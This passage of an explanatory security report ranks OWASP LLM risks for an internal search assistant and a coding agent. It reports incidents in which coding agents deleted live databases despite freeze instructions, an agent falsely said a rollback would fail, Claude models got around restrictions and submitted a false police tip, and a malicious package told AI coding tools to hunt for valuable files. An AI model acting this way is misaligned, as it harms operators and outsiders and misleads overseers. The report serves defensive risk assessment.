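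Failures can also hurt people who have never used the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

The argument is sound for a few categories, because known users with company accounts have little reason to run up the model bill, extract the system prompt or provoke an offensive answer. Internal use makes many attacks less likely without making them less harmful. In the earlier scores for Prompt Injection (LLM01), for example, the coding agent had a lower likelihood than the retailer chatbot but a much higher business impact.

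### A staff search assistant

Suppose a company with 3,000 employees sets up an assistant that answers their questions using policies, project files, contracts and personnel documents. The assistant can't send or change anything, and its chat window displays only plain text. The company has tested that searches respect each employee's file permissions, but nobody has reviewed those permissions for years.

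The table ranks each category by how much loss the company could prevent, for itself and others, by fixing that weakness alone. This order differs from OWASP's.

| Place (OWASP's place) | Category | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Old permissions let employees find files they should not see |
| 2 (7) | Misinformation | Employees act on answers about leave, safety and contracts |
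| 3 (9) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The index may keep passages after someone deletes a document or withdraws access |
| 4 (1) | Prompt Injection | Outsiders write some of the documents, but the assistant can't send data out |
| 5 (5) | Data and Model Poisoning | One altered policy could mislead everyone, but few people can edit policies |
| 6 (4) | Supply Chain | A compromised component could read every document, but this is unlikely |
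| 7 (8) | Hidden Context Exposure | The hidden text holds no secrets |
| 8 (6) | Unbounded Consumption | The company knows its users and can limit each one |
| 9 (10) | Improper Output Handling | The chat window displays only plain text |
| 10 (3) | Excessive Agency | No tool changes anything |

Disclosure comes first because this assistant, like the office assistant, can find files that have been over-shared for years. Suppose a manager once saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder that all staff can open. If 1% of employees ask the assistant about job cuts in a given week, about 30 of them may see the list. The permission check can't prevent this, because the folder's settings let everyone read the list.

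In an ordinary office, leaks should rank above Misinformation (LLM07). A wrong answer there usually wastes time, and the company can correct it, but it can't make 30 people forget a leaked redundancy list. There is still a good case for putting Misinformation first, since wrong answers probably occur every day while a serious leak may never happen. At a chemical plant where staff ask about safety procedures, Misinformation should come first, because one wrong answer could injure someone.

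Public software advisories help little with this order, because a company's outdated policy page or stale index would never produce one. Only one of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled involved Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09).

### The coding agent

The coding agent reads bug reports, runs commands without approval and writes changes that a second programmer reviews before release. The next ranking uses the same rule as the one for the staff search assistant, and it is also not OWASP's own. It assumes that the agent has the programmer's access, including to live systems, and that it finds code by file name and exact text.

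| Place (OWASP's place) | Category | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (3) | Excessive Agency | Its commands can delete live data, and nobody approves them |
| 2 (1) | Prompt Injection | Outsiders can plant instructions in bug reports and packages |
| 3 (4) | Supply Chain | A malicious package runs with the programmer's access |
| 4 (10) | Improper Output Handling | Generated code runs on the command line and later in the product |
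| 5 (2) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The agent can reach source code and keys |
| 6 (7) | Misinformation | False reports about tests or backups mislead programmers, who can usually check |
| 7 (6) | Unbounded Consumption | An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill overnight |
| 8 (5) | Data and Model Poisoning | Few outsiders could corrupt the model for this one company |
| 9 (8) | Hidden Context Exposure | The agent's instructions hold no secrets |
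| 10 (9) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The agent doesn't use similarity search |

### Deletions without an attacker

Excessive Agency (LLM03) ranks first mainly because coding agents have already destroyed live systems in ordinary work. Fortune (2025) describes a case involving Replit's coding agent, based on posts by Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report on an AWS outage that involved Amazon's own agent, Kiro. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* covers a case at PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, based on an account by its founder, Jeremy Crane.

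| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Deleted a live database | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Deleted a live database and its backups |
| Effect | Lost records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, later recovered | 13-hour interruption to a cost management service | 30-hour outage |
| What made it possible | Work in development could change the live database | The agent had its operator's permissions, which were too broad | An access token worked outside the test environment |

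The agents at Replit and PocketOS both had instructions not to do this. In the Replit case, Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the database, the agent can't delete it even if the model ignores the instruction.

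Amazon disputes the account of its outage. A spokesperson quoted by The Standard blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI", and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the agent's involvement a coincidence. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make changes, but a human error gave it more access than expected. The dispute affects who is to blame but hardly affects the ranking, because Amazon's explanation also fits OWASP's definition of Excessive Agency, which includes accounts with more permissions than the job needs.

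PocketOS already had a separate test environment, and the agent was working in it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the token's broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from there. The cloud provider, Railway, deleted the data after a single request without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the database. A narrower token or a confirmation step could have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited it.

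The lasting damage was smaller than one would expect from the headlines. According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), the incident ended well for PocketOS thanks to Railway. Lemkin recovered the Replit data even though the agent had told him a rollback would not work. The agent's false report was an example of Misinformation, and the records might have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed it. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

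Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports a later, similar accident in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to links that make one folder appear inside another. A command that deletes the apparent copy can delete the real files.

These cases show how agents cause damage but not how often. Nobody knows how many agents worked that week without deleting anything, and dramatic losses get more attention than small ones. The agents' explanations are also poor evidence of why they acted as they did. Replit's agent attributed its actions to panic, but a model can generate a plausible reason without any record of what caused its earlier output.

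### Injections, packages and faulty code

Excessive Agency ranks above Prompt Injection because limiting the agent's permissions reduces the damage from both, while even a perfect defence against injections would not have protected any of the three systems in the table. Prompt Injection may still cause the worst single loss, since stolen keys may do more harm than a deletion that a backup can reverse.

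Supply Chain (LLM04) ranks close behind because attackers have already exploited it. In August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. When a programmer installed one, it stole keys and instructed any AI coding tools on the machine to search for valuable files. The company can reduce this risk by pinning the versions of the packages it uses and waiting a few days before installing new releases.

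Improper Output Handling (LLM10) covers faulty code that the agent writes and the company releases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That figure shows that the problem is widespread, but it counts a company with one short outage the same as a company with 50. It also can't show whether human-written code would have failed less often. The category ranks below the top three for internal tools because a second programmer reviews every change, although the review helps less if the agent writes code faster than people can read it.

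### Anthropic's October 2026 report

An AI company's own tests can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
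- using link shorteners to avoid a limit in a tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

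The false tip fits Excessive Agency, because the test let a model submit real forms without anyone's approval. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The PocketOS deletion looks similar, since Chandler reports that the agent deleted the volume to resolve a mismatch in its login credentials. A company could therefore require its coding agent to stop and ask for help whenever a system refuses it access.

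Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September, in which models attacked real outside systems during tests. It considers that more serious behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. The cases therefore show what can happen but can't be used to score its likelihood. Anthropic was still reviewing its internal use of Claude and, in the meantime, switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company could take a milder step and let its coding agent reach only the few sites it needs.

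### Legal and reputational damage without customers

A company still has legal duties to its staff, clients and other outsiders when it uses an internal tool, even though the tool can't mislead a customer directly, as Air Canada's chatbot did. The GDPR protects employees' data too, so letting all staff read a colleague's medical certificate may break the law even if the file never leaves the company. An employee who misses a deadline for parental leave because of the assistant's answer may have a claim against the employer. A client's contract may also forbid the company from showing the client's files to staff outside the project.

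Most of the coding agent's legal risk comes from the product it helps build. An outage can breach a service contract, whoever or whatever caused it. If faulty code injures someone, the company that sells the software may be liable under the EU's new product liability rules, even if every customer thinks a person wrote the code.

Reputational damage is usually smaller than for a public chatbot, because outsiders don't see each mistake. But a company can't count on secrecy. AWS kept its postmortem internal, but people familiar with the outage described it to the Financial Times. The Philadelphia police announced the false tip themselves. Stan reports that White House officials then said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents. Even if an incident stays secret, employees who have read a redundancy list may look for other jobs.

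### AI services that staff use without approval

A company can secure its official tools and still lose data through employees' unapproved use of AI, which security companies call "shadow AI". In 2023, Samsung restricted the use of public chatbots after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, 20% of which had suffered one involving shadow AI. The share among all organisations is probably lower. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. The extra cost may also have other causes, since a company that doesn't know which services its staff use may have weak security in general. The breaches happened before March 2025, and use of AI at work has grown since then.

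When an employee pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, the result is Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02). None of the ten categories describes the cause, which is the use of unapproved AI tools (shadow AI), because the company has no application to repair. The company should therefore give shadow AI its own row, next to Disclosure in the ranking for the staff search assistant. Its remedies also differ and include training, blocking some websites and offering an approved service that staff want to use. If the company restricts its official assistant so heavily that it can't answer ordinary questions, employees may go back to their personal accounts.

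### What would change each order

The table shows how each change, made on its own, would affect the top three risks. These are judgements based on the same assumptions as the full rankings.

| Tool | Change | New top three |
|---|---|---|
| Staff search | The company reviews and corrects file permissions | LLM07, LLM02, LLM09 |
| Staff search | Contractors can use it | LLM02, LLM09, LLM07 |
| Staff search | It can also change personnel records | LLM02, LLM03, LLM07 |
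| Coding agent | It can only read code and suggest changes | LLM10, LLM04, LLM01 |
| Coding agent | It works in a test environment with no route to live systems or their keys | LLM04, LLM10, LLM01 |
| Coding agent | A programmer approves every command | LLM01, LLM04, LLM03 |
| Coding agent | Contractors can use it | LLM03, LLM01, LLM02 |

Contractors are harder to trust than other internal users because they may also work for a competitor and will leave when the project ends. With contractors, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses move up the ranking for staff search because the index may still return passages to someone who has lost access to the original document. Sensitive Information Disclosure moves up for the coding agent because a contractor might use it to read code from other projects.

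A separate test environment reduces the coding agent's risk more than approval does, provided that nothing in it gives access to the live systems. PocketOS's environment did not meet this condition. With proper separation, a mistaken deletion destroys only test data. Supply Chain then becomes the top risk, because a malicious package can still end up in the finished product.

Requiring approval for every command prevents obvious accidents, but programmers may stop reading the requests. Suppose 40 programmers each use an agent that runs 150 commands a day. At five seconds each, the 6,000 approvals take more than eight hours of staff time a day. If the company requires approval only for commands that delete something or reach outside the test environment, and these make up 2% of the total, programmers could spend 30 seconds on each of the 120 daily requests and take one hour in all. Prompt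 Injection ranks first in this version because an attacker can hide a harmful step in a script that looks routine, like the earlier test script that uploads passwords.
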